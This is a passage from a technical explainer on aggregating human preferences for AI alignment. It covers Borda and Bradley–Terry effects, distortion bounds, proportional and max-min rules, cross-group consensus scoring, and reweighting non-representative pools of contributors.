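Real reward models don't meet the idealised conditions, because they must score answers to all questions with one set of parameters. Micha (2025) reports in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that when the score is a linear function of an answer's features, Bradley–Terry fitting can rank an answer below another that every person likes less. The fit spreads its errors over all comparisons, so more numerous comparisons can outweigh a unanimous one. Micha describes a rule based on Copeland's that always respects unanimity, and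 that follows the majority on every pair whenever some reward function can do so. Halpern and colleagues add that the failure extends to richer classes of reward model. These results prove that such failures can happen, but don't measure how often they occur in trained systems.

### Whether B should win

The case against B is that most people prefer A to B, and Bradley–Terry fitting would have put A slightly ahead if the developer had never collected C. Everybody ranks C below B, so C is not a serious candidate, yet including it puts B ahead of A unless C makes up less than 2% of the answers that the developer draws for comparison.

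Language models often produce many versions of one answer in slightly different words, and each version is counted, which gives power to whoever generates the answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates. It leaves people's weights unchanged, but someone must first decide when two answers count as near-duplicates.

Borda also rewards tactical judging. Suppose the 49% really rank the answers B, A, C. If they report this honestly, A gets 1.51 points and B gets 1.49. By pretending to prefer C to A, they make B win.

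The case for B is that everyone ranks it first or second, while 49% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours broadly acceptable options over those backed by a narrow majority. In a divided community this can look like a fair compromise, especially if the same 51% would otherwise win every question. Critics object that broad acceptability favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

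How good a compromise B is depends on how much people care, which their rankings don't show. Suppose everyone values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their last at 0. Then A is worth 0.51 on average and B is worth 0.745. Now suppose the majority values A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0, while the minority is nearly indifferent and values B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0.8. Then A is worth 0.90 on average and B only 0.54. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a developer who has only the rankings can't tell the two communities apart. B is the better choice if the minority dislikes A about as strongly as the majority likes it, and a developer who relies on Borda in effect assumes this.

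### Strength of preference and common scales

The obvious way to account for how strongly people prefer an answer is to ask them for ratings. Suppose three contributors rate two answers, A and B, from 0 to 10. Ana gives A 10 and B 0, while Ben and Carla each give A 4 and B 6. A totals 18 and B totals 12, so Ana's strong preference for A outweighs Ben and Carla's mild preferences for B.

But perhaps Ben and Carla just avoid the ends of the scale. The developer can correct for this by stretching each person's ratings so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest 1:

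rescaled rating = (rating − person's lowest) / (person's highest − person's lowest)

Now A gets 1 point, from Ana, and B gets 2, from Ben and Carla. Each rating point from Ben or Carla counts five times as much as one from Ana, because their ratings span 2 points and hers span 10. With two answers, this kind of rescaling always reduces the ratings to a majority vote.

With more answers, the result can depend on one that nobody wants. If the developer adds an answer C that all three contributors rate 0, Ben's and Carla's ratings span 6 points, so each of them gives A 4/6 and B 1. The totals are then 2.33 for A and 2 for B, so adding C makes A win again.

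Other common scales shift influence in different ways. If a developer requires each person's ratings to add up to 1, someone who likes only one of ten answers gives it a full point, while someone who likes all ten equally gives each a tenth of a point.

Giving everyone's ratings a common range makes sense if people differ mainly in how they use rating scales. It also limits exaggeration, since nobody can gain extra weight by claiming to care enormously about everything. However, it erases real differences in what people have at stake, which stake-based weights are meant to capture. If eviction matters five times as much to a tenant as to a landlord, a common range removes that difference. The developer can't tell from the ratings alone whether people differ in their stakes or in how they use the scale, and so needs other evidence about people's lives or has to make a moral judgment.

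### How much welfare comparisons can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyzes how much average utility people can lose when a developer sees only comparisons. It defines a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any assistant could have given people to the average utility the trained assistant gives them. At a distortion of 2, people may get half of what was possible. The definition requires utilities that can be added across people, and the paper assumes that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1. This is less demanding than assuming a common range, because a person's utilities need not reach either end.

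They also assume that each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the scores replaced by that person's own utilities multiplied by a number η. The larger η is, the more closely choices follow utility. Suppose η is 5, and ten people in a hundred value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining ninety value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.044. The ten choose A 99.3% of the time. The ninety care so little that they choose the other answer only 55.5% of the time. Overall, A wins half of its comparisons, and so does every other answer. Yet A is worth 0.10 on average, and the others about 0.04. If there are many other answers and each person makes one comparison, no method can find A except by luck, and people get about two fifths of the utility they could have had.

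Gölz and colleagues use populations like this to prove that no method working from one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

For RLHF, they prove an upper bound equal to the square of this number, provided that training can move the assistant any distance from its starting point.

| η | How often people choose an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
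|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because inconsistent choices show how strong a preference is. If people choose A over B only 55% of the time, they probably care little about the difference, but if they always choose the answer they like better, a slight preference looks the same as a strong one.

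In practice, developers limit how far training can move an assistant from its starting point. Under that limit, RLHF can do far worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially in η. Gölz and colleagues construct an example in which nearly all comparisons involving answers a or b are against an answer c that the assistant can hardly ever give. Fitting those comparisons well makes the reward model rank a and b in the wrong order, although these are the only two answers the assistant can really choose between.

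Nash learning, an alternative that skips the reward model, achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee with or without such a limit. It looks for an assistant whose answers no rival's would beat more than half the time. It isn't the best method in every case, though. In the 51–49 example, Nash learning without such a limit always gives A, because a majority prefers A to each of the others. If people's first, second and third choices are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, this yields an average of 0.51 when 0.745 was possible.

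Collecting a little more information from each person can help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of people the population contains. A developer could then maximise the sum of utilities, the product or any other measure of welfare. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel. However, Gölz and colleagues show that extra comparisons don't improve the guarantee for any rule that is unlikely to choose an option that loses every majority contest. To pick out an answer that a few people value intensely, a method must sometimes choose one that most people vote against.

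Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person for training, and used held-out ratings to measure how well the resulting mix of coffees served people. They assumed that people always choose the coffee they rate higher, a case in which the theory provides no guarantee.

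The losses were modest. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-off of six overlapping groups, meaning the best permitted mix would have been worth 28% more to that group. The figure was 1.08 for a method that served different mixes to different groups, and 1.12 for picking a coffee at random. Compared with picking at random, the methods that served everyone the same mix raised average welfare across the whole population but lowered it for several groups.

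## Minorities, groups and agreement across them

Suppose 51 of 100 contributors prefer answer A and 49 prefer answer B. If everyone has equal weight, the fitted score gap is log(51/49), or 0.04. With the training strength used earlier (β = 3), the assistant gives A 53% of the time. At β = 100 it gives A 98% of the time. An assistant trained purely to maximise reward gives A every time, but would give B every time if two of the 51 changed their minds. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a near tie like this to argue that neither standard training nor Nash learning reflects how people are divided.

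Losing one vote by 51 to 49 is no great injustice. The trouble comes when the same 49% lose on every question. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) traces this to the training objective, which puts minorities at a disadvantage before anyone uses the system, though its experiments use only controlled data. There are three main remedies:

- **Proportional representation** gives each group a share of the result that matches its share of the population. For a single question, the chance of answer y is the sum of w(g) over the groups whose favourite is y, where w(g) is group g's share.
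- **The max-min rule** chooses the result that is best for the group it serves worst. If U(g, y) is how much group g values answer y, the rule picks the y with the largest value of min over g of U(g, y).
- **Agreement across groups** gives each answer the score p(1, y) × p(2, y) × …, where p(g, y) is the share of group g that approves of y.

In the near tie, a proportional assistant gives answer A 51% of the time. If each side values its own answer at 1 and the other side's at 0, a max-min assistant gives each answer half the time. If neither side approves of the other's answer, both answers score zero for agreement, and the developer has to look for a third answer.

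### Three groups and three answers

Suppose a community has three groups, with 60%, 30% and 10% of the people. The first three rows of the table show how much each group values A, B and C.

| Result | Rule that picks it | 60% group | 30% group | 10% group | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A every time | Weighted sum | 10 | 2 | 0 | 6.6 |
| B every time | Product over all people | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5.2 |
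| C every time | Max-min, or product over groups | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| A 60%, B 30%, C 10% | Proportional lottery over favourites | 8.2 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 5.9 |

If the assistant always gives A, the smallest group can complain that it gets nothing. The majority can reply that, across 100 people, switching to C would lose 360 points and gain only 100. If the assistant always gives C, the majority can complain that its size doesn't matter, since max-min would pick C even if the smallest group were one person in a million.

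The proportional lottery gives the smallest group its fair share of answers but very little benefit, since 0.7 is less than it would get from B every time. The lottery does treat people equally in one sense, because everyone has the same chance of being the person whose favourite answer the assistant gives. But users may dislike getting advice by lottery, and a landlord who didn't like the first answer about eviction could ask again.

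All these comparisons assume the groups' values are on a common scale. If the smallest group's values were ten times larger (0, 10 and 40), max-min would pick B instead of C.

There are also rules between the sum and the worst case. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, work with weighted p-means:

M(y) = (Σ w(g) × U(g, y)^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average and picks A. As p approaches 0, it ranks answers in the same order as the product over all people, and picks B. At p = −1 it already picks C, and as p falls further it approaches max-min. Shapira and colleagues propose building a small set of assistants that together do nearly as well as possible across a wide range of such rules, so that people can compare them before committing to one. Someone still has to decide how much extra concern the worst-off deserve, which can't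 be determined from the data.

### Proportional shares from pairwise data

The proportional lottery is known as random dictatorship, because it amounts to picking one person at random and giving their favourite answer. Kim and colleagues judge rules by four conditions:

- **Monotonicity:** moving an answer up in people's rankings never lowers its chance.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers one answer to another, the rule favours it.
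- **Population-proportional alignment:** each answer's chance is at least α times the share of people who rank it first, for some α above zero.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** a group's share of the population limits how far it can raise its favourite by misreporting.

Random dictatorship meets all four, with α = 1. The Borda rule behind standard training and the rule behind Nash learning both fail the last two. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also uses random dictatorship as its main example of a rule under which nobody gains by lying.

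Pooled comparisons don't contain enough information to compute random dictatorship. Suppose half of one community ranks A > B > C and the other half C > B > A. In another community, half rank B > A > C and half C > A > B. Both communities split 50–50 on every pair, so their pooled data look the same. But random dictatorship would never choose B in the first community or A in the second, because nobody there ranks that option first.

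Kim and colleagues therefore work with upper limits. For each answer y, they find the rival it does worst against and call the share of people who prefer y to that rival u(y). The share who rank y first can't be larger than u(y), because those people prefer y to every rival. They then set

chance of y = u(y) / (sum of u over all answers)

In the 60–30–10 community, suppose everyone ranks the answers as their group values them. Then u is 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.1 for C, so the assistant gives A 55% of the time, B 36% and C 9%. B gets more than its 30% because the 40% who prefer it to A include people whose favourite is C. Every answer gets at least 1/1.1, or 91%, of its fair share. The guaranteed share is lower when there are many answers. With M answers, no method that uses only pairwise data can guarantee more than 2/M of the fair share in every community. For ten answers, that limit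 is 20%.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. In its most proportional setting, the worst-represented film got about 49% of its fair share, while standard training and Nash learning gave some films nothing. Its recommendations were less popular, though, beating a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard training and 77% for Nash learning. A parameter lets the developer balance proportionality against popularity, but no rule can be proportional and also always choose an answer that beats every rival by majority vote.

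The gains were less clear for language models. In a test on answer style, the worst-represented group got 50% of its fair share, compared with 38% under direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. In a test on level of expertise, it got 14%, compared with 13%. GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons and sorted the answers into groups, which made the measurements noisy. Developers who want proportional answers could avoid part of the problem by asking contributors which of several answers they like best, which reveals first choices directly.

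### Using several reward models

A developer can also keep disagreement alive by fitting several reward models and training one assistant on each. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each reward model a weight and call the set pairwise calibrated if the models preferring one answer to another have a total weight equal to the share of people with that preference. In the near tie, the reward models that prefer A must have a total weight of 0.51. The calibration error is the average, over pairs of answers, of

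(weight of reward models preferring y to z − share of people preferring y to z)²

The developer can pick an assistant at random for each request, show answers from all of them, or let users choose one. The method needs several people to judge each pair, but it doesn't require anyone to define groups or record who made which judgment. The number of reward models needed to reduce the error to ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

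On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models had a lower error than the best possible single model that always sides with the majority, and the gains tapered off at around six models. That single model is fairly easy to beat, because it is off by 49 points in a near tie.

A calibrated set may include a reward model that differs from most people's preferences. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that a developer can remove such outliers and keep a bound on the error, but an outlier may be the only model that represents a minority. If each group in the 60–30–10 community has its own reward model, weighted by the group's size, calibration is perfect. The majority's model differs from a randomly chosen person's preferences on 30% of comparisons, which is the lowest rate any model could achieve, and the smallest group's model differs on 70%. A cutoff at twice the lowest achievable rate,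 or 60%, would remove the smallest group's model. The typical error afterwards would be only about 8 points, so a developer who looked only at calibration would hardly notice that a tenth of the community was no longer represented.

Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* that n people's rankings cannot always be compressed into a smaller number k of rankings without losing pairwise proportionality. This property requires that if at least t × n/k people rank one answer above another, at least t of the k rankings do the same. For any k of at least 2 and any n of at least k + 2, there is a community for which no k rankings satisfy it. Their example for four people and two rankings has 24 options, and an exhaustive search found no failures with seven or fewer, so the problem may be rare in small cases. The result is compatible with the one on calibration,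 because calibration allows a small average error while pairwise proportionality requires every pair to meet its quota.

A different guarantee, which can always be met, lets minorities be represented together even if they disagree about which answer is best. It applies when compressing the rankings of n people into k rankings. If at least t × n/k people rank the same set of answers above all others, in any order, then at least t of the k rankings must do so too. For example, compressing the rankings of ten people from the 60–30–10 community into three gives a quota of 3.33 people. Neither minority is that large, but all four of their members rank B and C above A, so at least one of the three rankings must put B and C on top.

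### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) started the work on max-min training for language models, taking the rule from the economist Amartya Sen's account of egalitarian social choice. The paper first showed that a single reward model can predict a minority's choices poorly. When two groups were equally large, the model predicted one group's choices with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for that group and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

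Their method starts with one reward model for each presumed group. It assigns each contributor to the model that best predicts their choices, refits the models, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Then, at each step of training the assistant, it finds the group that the assistant currently serves worst and adjusts the assistant towards that group's reward model.

In one test, the max-min assistant beat the model it started from in 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. An assistant trained on a single reward model, with ten times as much data from the first group as from the second, won 55.1% and 45.1%. The minority gained a great deal and the majority lost nothing, but GPT-4 played both the contributors and the judges. In another experiment, one simulated group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, preferences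 that a single review can easily satisfy. An assistant can't satisfy both groups if one wants it to advise a landlord to start eviction at once and the other wants it to advise offering a repayment plan first. In conflicts of that kind, max-min helps the minority by serving the majority less well.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same idea to the training loss. If L(g) is the average loss on group g's comparisons, they look for the assistant that minimises

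max over g of L(g)

During training, the method raises the weight of groups with high losses and lowers the weight of the others. Ramesh and colleagues tested it on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, and it improved accuracy for the worst-served country. But each prompt named the country, so the model could learn a different answer for each one. The test shows that a model can learn the views of small or difficult groups, but not how to choose one answer for everybody.

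A group can also have a high loss because its members disagree with each other, even if the model treats them well. The loss can't fall below 0.69 for a group whose members split 50–50 on every question, compared with 0.33 for a group that splits 90–10. Max-min training could keep adding weight to the divided group without helping it. Ramesh and colleagues concede that their objective may be too conservative and may lower average performance, and they offer a version that balances the average against the worst case.

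*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes max-min training as the usual framework in practice for fairness between groups with different preferences, but finds that its estimates can be inaccurate. The paper tries to improve these estimates by learning traits the groups share. This seems sensible for small groups, which supply little data of their own, provided they resemble the other groups.

### Finding agreement across groups

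Polis, an online consultation tool that informed ride-sharing policy in Taiwan, looks for statements that opposing groups both accept. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's. The software fills in missing votes with estimates, places people with similar votes near each other on a two-dimensional map, and divides the map into groups. It then ranks the statements by what The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, calls group-informed consensus. For each group it computes

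(number who agree + 1) / (number who voted + 2)

and multiplies the results. The added 1 and 2 give a group with no votes a neutral score of 1/2 and keep a few votes from producing extreme values.

Suppose 100 people from the 60–30–10 community vote, Polis finds the same three groups, and people agree with any answer they value at 4 or more. Then A scores 0.003, B scores 0.08 and C scores 0.87. If people agree only with answers they value at 5 or more, C's score falls almost to zero and B wins. The winner therefore depends on how highly people must value an answer before they agree with it. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, scores each answer by its lowest approval rate in any group instead of by the product, which makes it a max-min rule for approval.

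Community Notes, on the social network X, needs no separate groups. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them. The core of the published algorithm works like this:

1. Ratings of "helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful" count as 1, 0.5 and 0.
2. The program predicts each rating as m + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note). Here m is a general baseline, i(rater) is how generous the rater is, and the two f values place the rater and the note on a scale of opinion that the program works out from the ratings alone.
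3. It chooses the values that best predict the actual ratings, with a penalty for large ones. The penalty is heavier for the i values, so the program attributes support to shared opinions where it can.
4. What remains is i(note), the support that shared opinions don't explain. A note with enough ratings qualifies for display if this value reaches about 0.40.

Suppose the program places two camps at −1 and +1, and we ignore the baseline, the raters' generosity and the penalties. A note that 90% of one camp and 10% of the other find helpful gets i(note) = 0.5. A note that 70% of both camps find helpful gets 0.7. If the first camp makes up 90% of the raters, the first note has the higher average rating, at 82% against 70%, but the second still ranks higher.

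A developer could use i(note) as a reward score for an assistant's answers. But an assistant has to respond even when no answer has support from both camps, whereas a social network can leave a post without a note. The developer needs another rule for those cases.

### Who draws the groups

Merging the two smaller groups in the 60–30–10 community creates a 40% group that, on average, values A at 1.5 and B and C at 4 each. B and C are now equally good for the worst-off group, but the majority values B at 6 and C at 4. Although nobody's opinions have changed, a developer with good reason to prefer C would now have trouble defending it, because the average hides the people who value B at 1.

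Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a starker example. Two equally large groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model swaps the two groups' rates. Its predictions still match the population's 50–50 split, even though they are wrong for both groups.

Drawing finer groups exposes such errors but leaves fewer people in each. In a pool of 1,000, a group with 10% of the people has 100 members, and an estimate of an evenly split opinion has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Splitting that group into ten equal subgroups raises the error to 16 points in each. Five characteristics with four categories each would produce 1,024 groups, more than the number of people in the pool. People also belong to several groups at once, and Wu and Bodhwani point out that a simple weighted sum doesn't work when groups overlap.

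Demographic groups are easy to check against a census, but Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues object that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Grouping people by their votes avoids this problem, though the groups may then change with the questions. The Computational Democracy Project concedes in *Opinion Group* that there is no one "right way" to find them. A developer can at least fix the groups before seeing how they affect the result, and report whether other reasonable groupings would change it. If they would, the developer should say that the result depends partly on its choice of groups.

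### Vetoes, bland answers and shared prejudice

Chorus Labs' *Groups and consensus*, the documentation for a similar tool, states that groups get equal weight regardless of size so that smaller ones are heard. This gives each member of a 10% group six times the say of a member of a 60% group. It can also give a group what is in effect a veto, because one group's disagreement can pull down the product of all the groups' scores. Polis's formula weakens this effect for very small groups. If all three members of a group disagree with a statement, its score is multiplied by 1/5, compared with 1/32 for a group of thirty.

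A developer can soften the veto further by raising each group's figure to the power of its population share. This gives the product over all people, and with the values in the table it picks B instead of C. Whether a small group should have a veto depends on what it has at stake. There is a good case for one if the 10% group are tenants and the question is whether to evict them, but not if they merely dislike the assistant's tone.

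Cross-group rules also favour bland answers. Landlords and tenants would agree that an assistant should "treat both sides fairly", partly because each side can interpret the phrase to fit its own view. That doesn't help a landlord decide what to do about two months' unpaid rent. A developer can reduce the problem by asking people to compare complete answers to real questions and by excluding unhelpful ones. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues, but warn that an apparently neutral answer may contain biased framing and that too many refusals make an assistant less useful.

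The most serious objection is that groups may agree on something unjust. If every group in a community thinks it fine to beat a dog, an AI using the weighted sum, the proportional lottery, max-min or the cross-group product will recommend it. People outside the community can be wronged in the same way, as when rival factions of landlords agree on how to treat tenants.

Protecting minorities can make matters worse when the minority's view is unjust. If 2% of contributors favour cruelty to animals, a proportional assistant recommends it to one user in fifty. Under max-min, those contributors could pull the answer towards cruelty for everyone if they rate every decent answer near zero. A developer therefore has to rule some answers out before combining anyone's judgments. Since the developer could also use this power to exclude views that are merely unpopular, it should publish the limits and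 give a reason for each that doesn't rest on how few people hold the view.

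## Representativeness and the people who do not take part

To give each group its proper weight in the result, a developer has to know what the group's members think. The developer learns this from the contributors, who are rarely a representative sample of the group.

A pool of contributors is representative of a target population if its opinions match the population's. Developers can't check this directly, because the population's opinions are what they are trying to find out, so they compare the pool with the population on traits that a census records, such as age, sex and education. Wu and Bodhwani point out that anyone who calls a pool representative has to say which population they mean. A pool in which 70% of people have a university degree over-represents graduates if it is meant to represent a country where 35% have one, but it might represent the users of an assistant for law firms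 quite well.

### Weighting a pool to match a population

The standard correction is post-stratification, which gives each person in group g the weight

w(g) = (g's share of the population) / (g's share of the pool)

Suppose 1,000 contributors choose between answers A and B, and the target population is the country where 35% are graduates.

| | Graduates | Everyone else | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
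| Share of the population | 35% | 65% | 100% |
| Weight of each contributor | 0.5 | 2.17 | 1 on average |
| Support for A | 60% | 40% | 54% unweighted, 47% weighted |

The weights turn a majority for A into a majority for B. With the idealised training used earlier (β = 3, equal start), the assistant gives A 62% of the time without the weights and 41% with them.

As in the example of the busy contributors, the correction is the group's excess share (35 percentage points) times the difference in support (20 points), or 7 points. So weighting on a trait is worthwhile only if the trait affects both who takes part and what people prefer.

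Unequal weights also make the estimate less precise, because the result now depends heavily on 300 people. The effective number of contributors measures the loss:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (700 × 0.5² + 300 × 2.17²) ≈ 632

The weighted pool is about as informative as 632 people with equal weights, and the standard error rises from 1.6 to about 2 points. This increase is small compared with the 7-point error that weighting removes. But the developer loses the same precision when the two groups agree and there is no error to remove. Recruiting 350 graduates and 650 others would have avoided the loss.

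A developer correcting for several traits often knows the population's total for each trait but not for every combination. Raking adjusts the weights for one trait at a time and repeats the cycle until all the totals match. Suppose half the population is over 45, and the pool consists of 500 younger graduates, 200 older graduates, 200 younger non-graduates and 100 older non-graduates. After the correction for education, people over 45 hold 32% of the total weight. Raising their share to half pushes the graduates' share slightly off target, to 34%, and another round or two corrects both. The final weights run from 0.38 for a younger graduate to 3.38 for an older non-graduate, and the effective number falls to about 546. Raking relies on the pool for how the traits go together, so if older non-graduates are scarcer in the population than the pool implies, they end up with too much weight.

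Both methods assume that contributors in a group think like the members of the group who did not take part. Non-graduates who sign up to rate AI answers may well be unusually fond of technology. If 40% of them favour A but only 20% of all non-graduates do, then 34% of the whole population favours A, and the weights have corrected only 7 points of a 20-point error. A developer could not see this in the data, but could look for signs of it by comparing people who joined at once with people who joined only after reminders or higher pay, since reluctant contributors may be closer to those who never join.

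Pay partly determines who joins a study. Dai reports that a typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that participants at her workshop were unsure how this rate affects who takes part.

### What the large datasets found

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, set out to recruit more widely than earlier projects. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the online platform Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. Each person filled in a survey about their background and values, then talked with AI models about subjects of their own choosing and rated the answers. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The researchers aimed for 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national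 studies, with quotas that kept any one region from dominating.

The resulting pool still skews white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. Weights can't correct for the absence of people who don't speak English, because a group with no contributors has a pool share of zero, and the formula for a group's weight divides by that share.

Kirk and colleagues used the data to test how much the choice of contributors matters. They drew many samples from the British and American pools, found the model each sample rated highest on average, and measured how well that model would have suited various parts of the population. Samples of 10 people picked poor models more often than samples of 100. The population as a whole did worse when 100 American men chose than when a representative 100 did. Samples of 100 white Americans seemed to pick models that suited the whole population slightly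 better than a representative sample's picks did, so a developer who judged the samples by average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white ones, even though non-white people were worse off.

No sample could have pleased everyone. Americans picked the most popular model's answer at most 45% of the time when it was shown beside three others. Researchers still use the dataset, and *PRISM-X* (2026) uses it for experiments in adapting models to individual users.

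An older project started from people whom pollsters had already recruited and weighted. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had put to panels of Americans. For each question they worked out the distribution of answers in the whole country and in 60 groups, using Pew's survey weights to correct for who had responded. They then put the same questions to nine language models and scored the match on each question as

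match = 1 − distance / (number of answer options − 1)

The distance is how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the people's. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everybody chooses "a great deal". A model that always picks the next option scores 0.67, and one that always picks "not at all" scores 0.

Each of the 60 groups matched the country as a whole better than any of the nine models did. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback matched it worse than the company's largest model without that training, and leaned towards the opinions of liberal, well-educated and well-paid people. All nine models poorly matched people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. Almost none of the workers described in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper were over 65, which fits the pattern. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding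 that the workers caused the pattern, because OpenAI had not published who supplied the data for the models they tested.

These models are several generations old, so their scores are out of date, but one finding still matters for any attempt to fix the problem with weights. The most heavily trained model often put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, even where the group it resembled was divided. Weighting the contributors perfectly would not have prevented this, since this kind of training can turn a modest majority into near-certainty. Santurkar and colleagues also doubt that models should aim to match people's opinions perfectly, because that would include matching their prejudices.

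Better recruitment is also of little use when contributors have to choose between similar answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model never drafts the religious reply, religious contributors can't choose it, however much weight they have.

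To find out how common this is, the researchers had the polling firm YouGov recruit nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers had edited some of the answers to express opposing values, such as traditional versus secular values, or personal autonomy versus economic and physical security. People differed widely within every country. The researchers also collected answers to the same requests from 21 language models. The models' English answers clustered around secular values and personal autonomy, and matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

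Asking a model for four answers at once, and telling it to represent diverse values, raised the share of answer sets with at least one traditional option from 15% to 60%, and the share with an option favouring security from 30% to 53%. The researchers then fine-tuned models towards each kind of value on PRISM's prompts, with GPT-4o judging in place of contributors. Fine-tuning on PRISM's original answers hardly changed the models, but after fine-tuning on the more varied answers, the judge preferred them to the original models in about 70% to 90% of cases.

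Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how opinion splits on a single question, which PRISM rarely allows. A subset of 2,215 contributors is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers avoid calling it representative because they did not match it on education or region, though they had matched the survey on both. Education was the trait that reversed the result in the worked example above.

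### Choosing the mix of a jury

Post-stratification takes its target shares from a census. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the person who deploys a model choose them. Their example is a system that flags toxic comments, and it works as follows:

1. The system learns from 107,620 comments, each rated by five people out of a pool of 17,280, to predict how each individual rater would judge a comment that nobody has rated yet.
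2. The deployer fills the seats of a jury, normally twelve, by naming traits, such as six women and six men, or four Black jurors.
3. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury.
4. The median jury's verdict decides.

A group's share of the jury seats replaces its population share when calculating weights. If a group makes up 10% of the raters and gets four of the twelve seats, each of its members has on average 3.3 times the weight they would have in a random draw. The deployer can see each juror's predicted vote and ask for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. The mix of jurors can also vary with the subject. For example, a news site might reserve four seats for women for comments on an article about women's rights.

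In a test, 18 moderators of online communities designed juries. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the dataset would have supplied by default, and they changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The method lets a developer give extra seats to the people a comment attacks, who have more at stake. It also makes the choice of jurors visible, whereas a developer who trains on majority verdicts makes a similar choice without stating it.

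However, the jurors never see the comment; the system predicts their ratings. On a scale from 0 to 4, the predictions for individuals were off by 0.62 on average, far better than the 1.05 of a standard model that predicts one rating for everybody. The system can still attribute ratings to people that they would not give. Taking the median over many juries cancels out mistakes about a few jurors, but not mistakes that misjudge a whole group in the same direction. Those seem most likely for groups with few raters, which are often the groups that the deployer wants to hear more from.

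### Deciding whom to ask

A developer can also deal with imbalance while collecting the data. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who can afford human labels for only a fifth of the comparisons. An AI model predicts each person's other choices from a profile of that person. Its predictions are less accurate for some people, and without correction the training data would misstate those people's preferences.

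The paper measures how well the data represent person i by

U(i) = 1 − average squared error of the labels for person i

where a human label counts as having no error. The developer then chooses which labels to buy so as to make the following sum as large as possible:

sum over i of w(i) × (U(i) + ε)^ρ / ρ

Here ε is a small constant, 0.5 in the experiments, and a logarithm replaces the power when ρ is 0. The weight w(i) is higher for people the application is meant to serve, such as students who like guided questions when the product is a tutor. The exponent ρ works like the p in the weighted p-means described earlier, so lowering it from 1 gives more priority to people whose preferences the data currently represent badly.

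The value of one more human label is roughly proportional to

expected error removed × w(i) × (U(i) + ε)^(ρ − 1)

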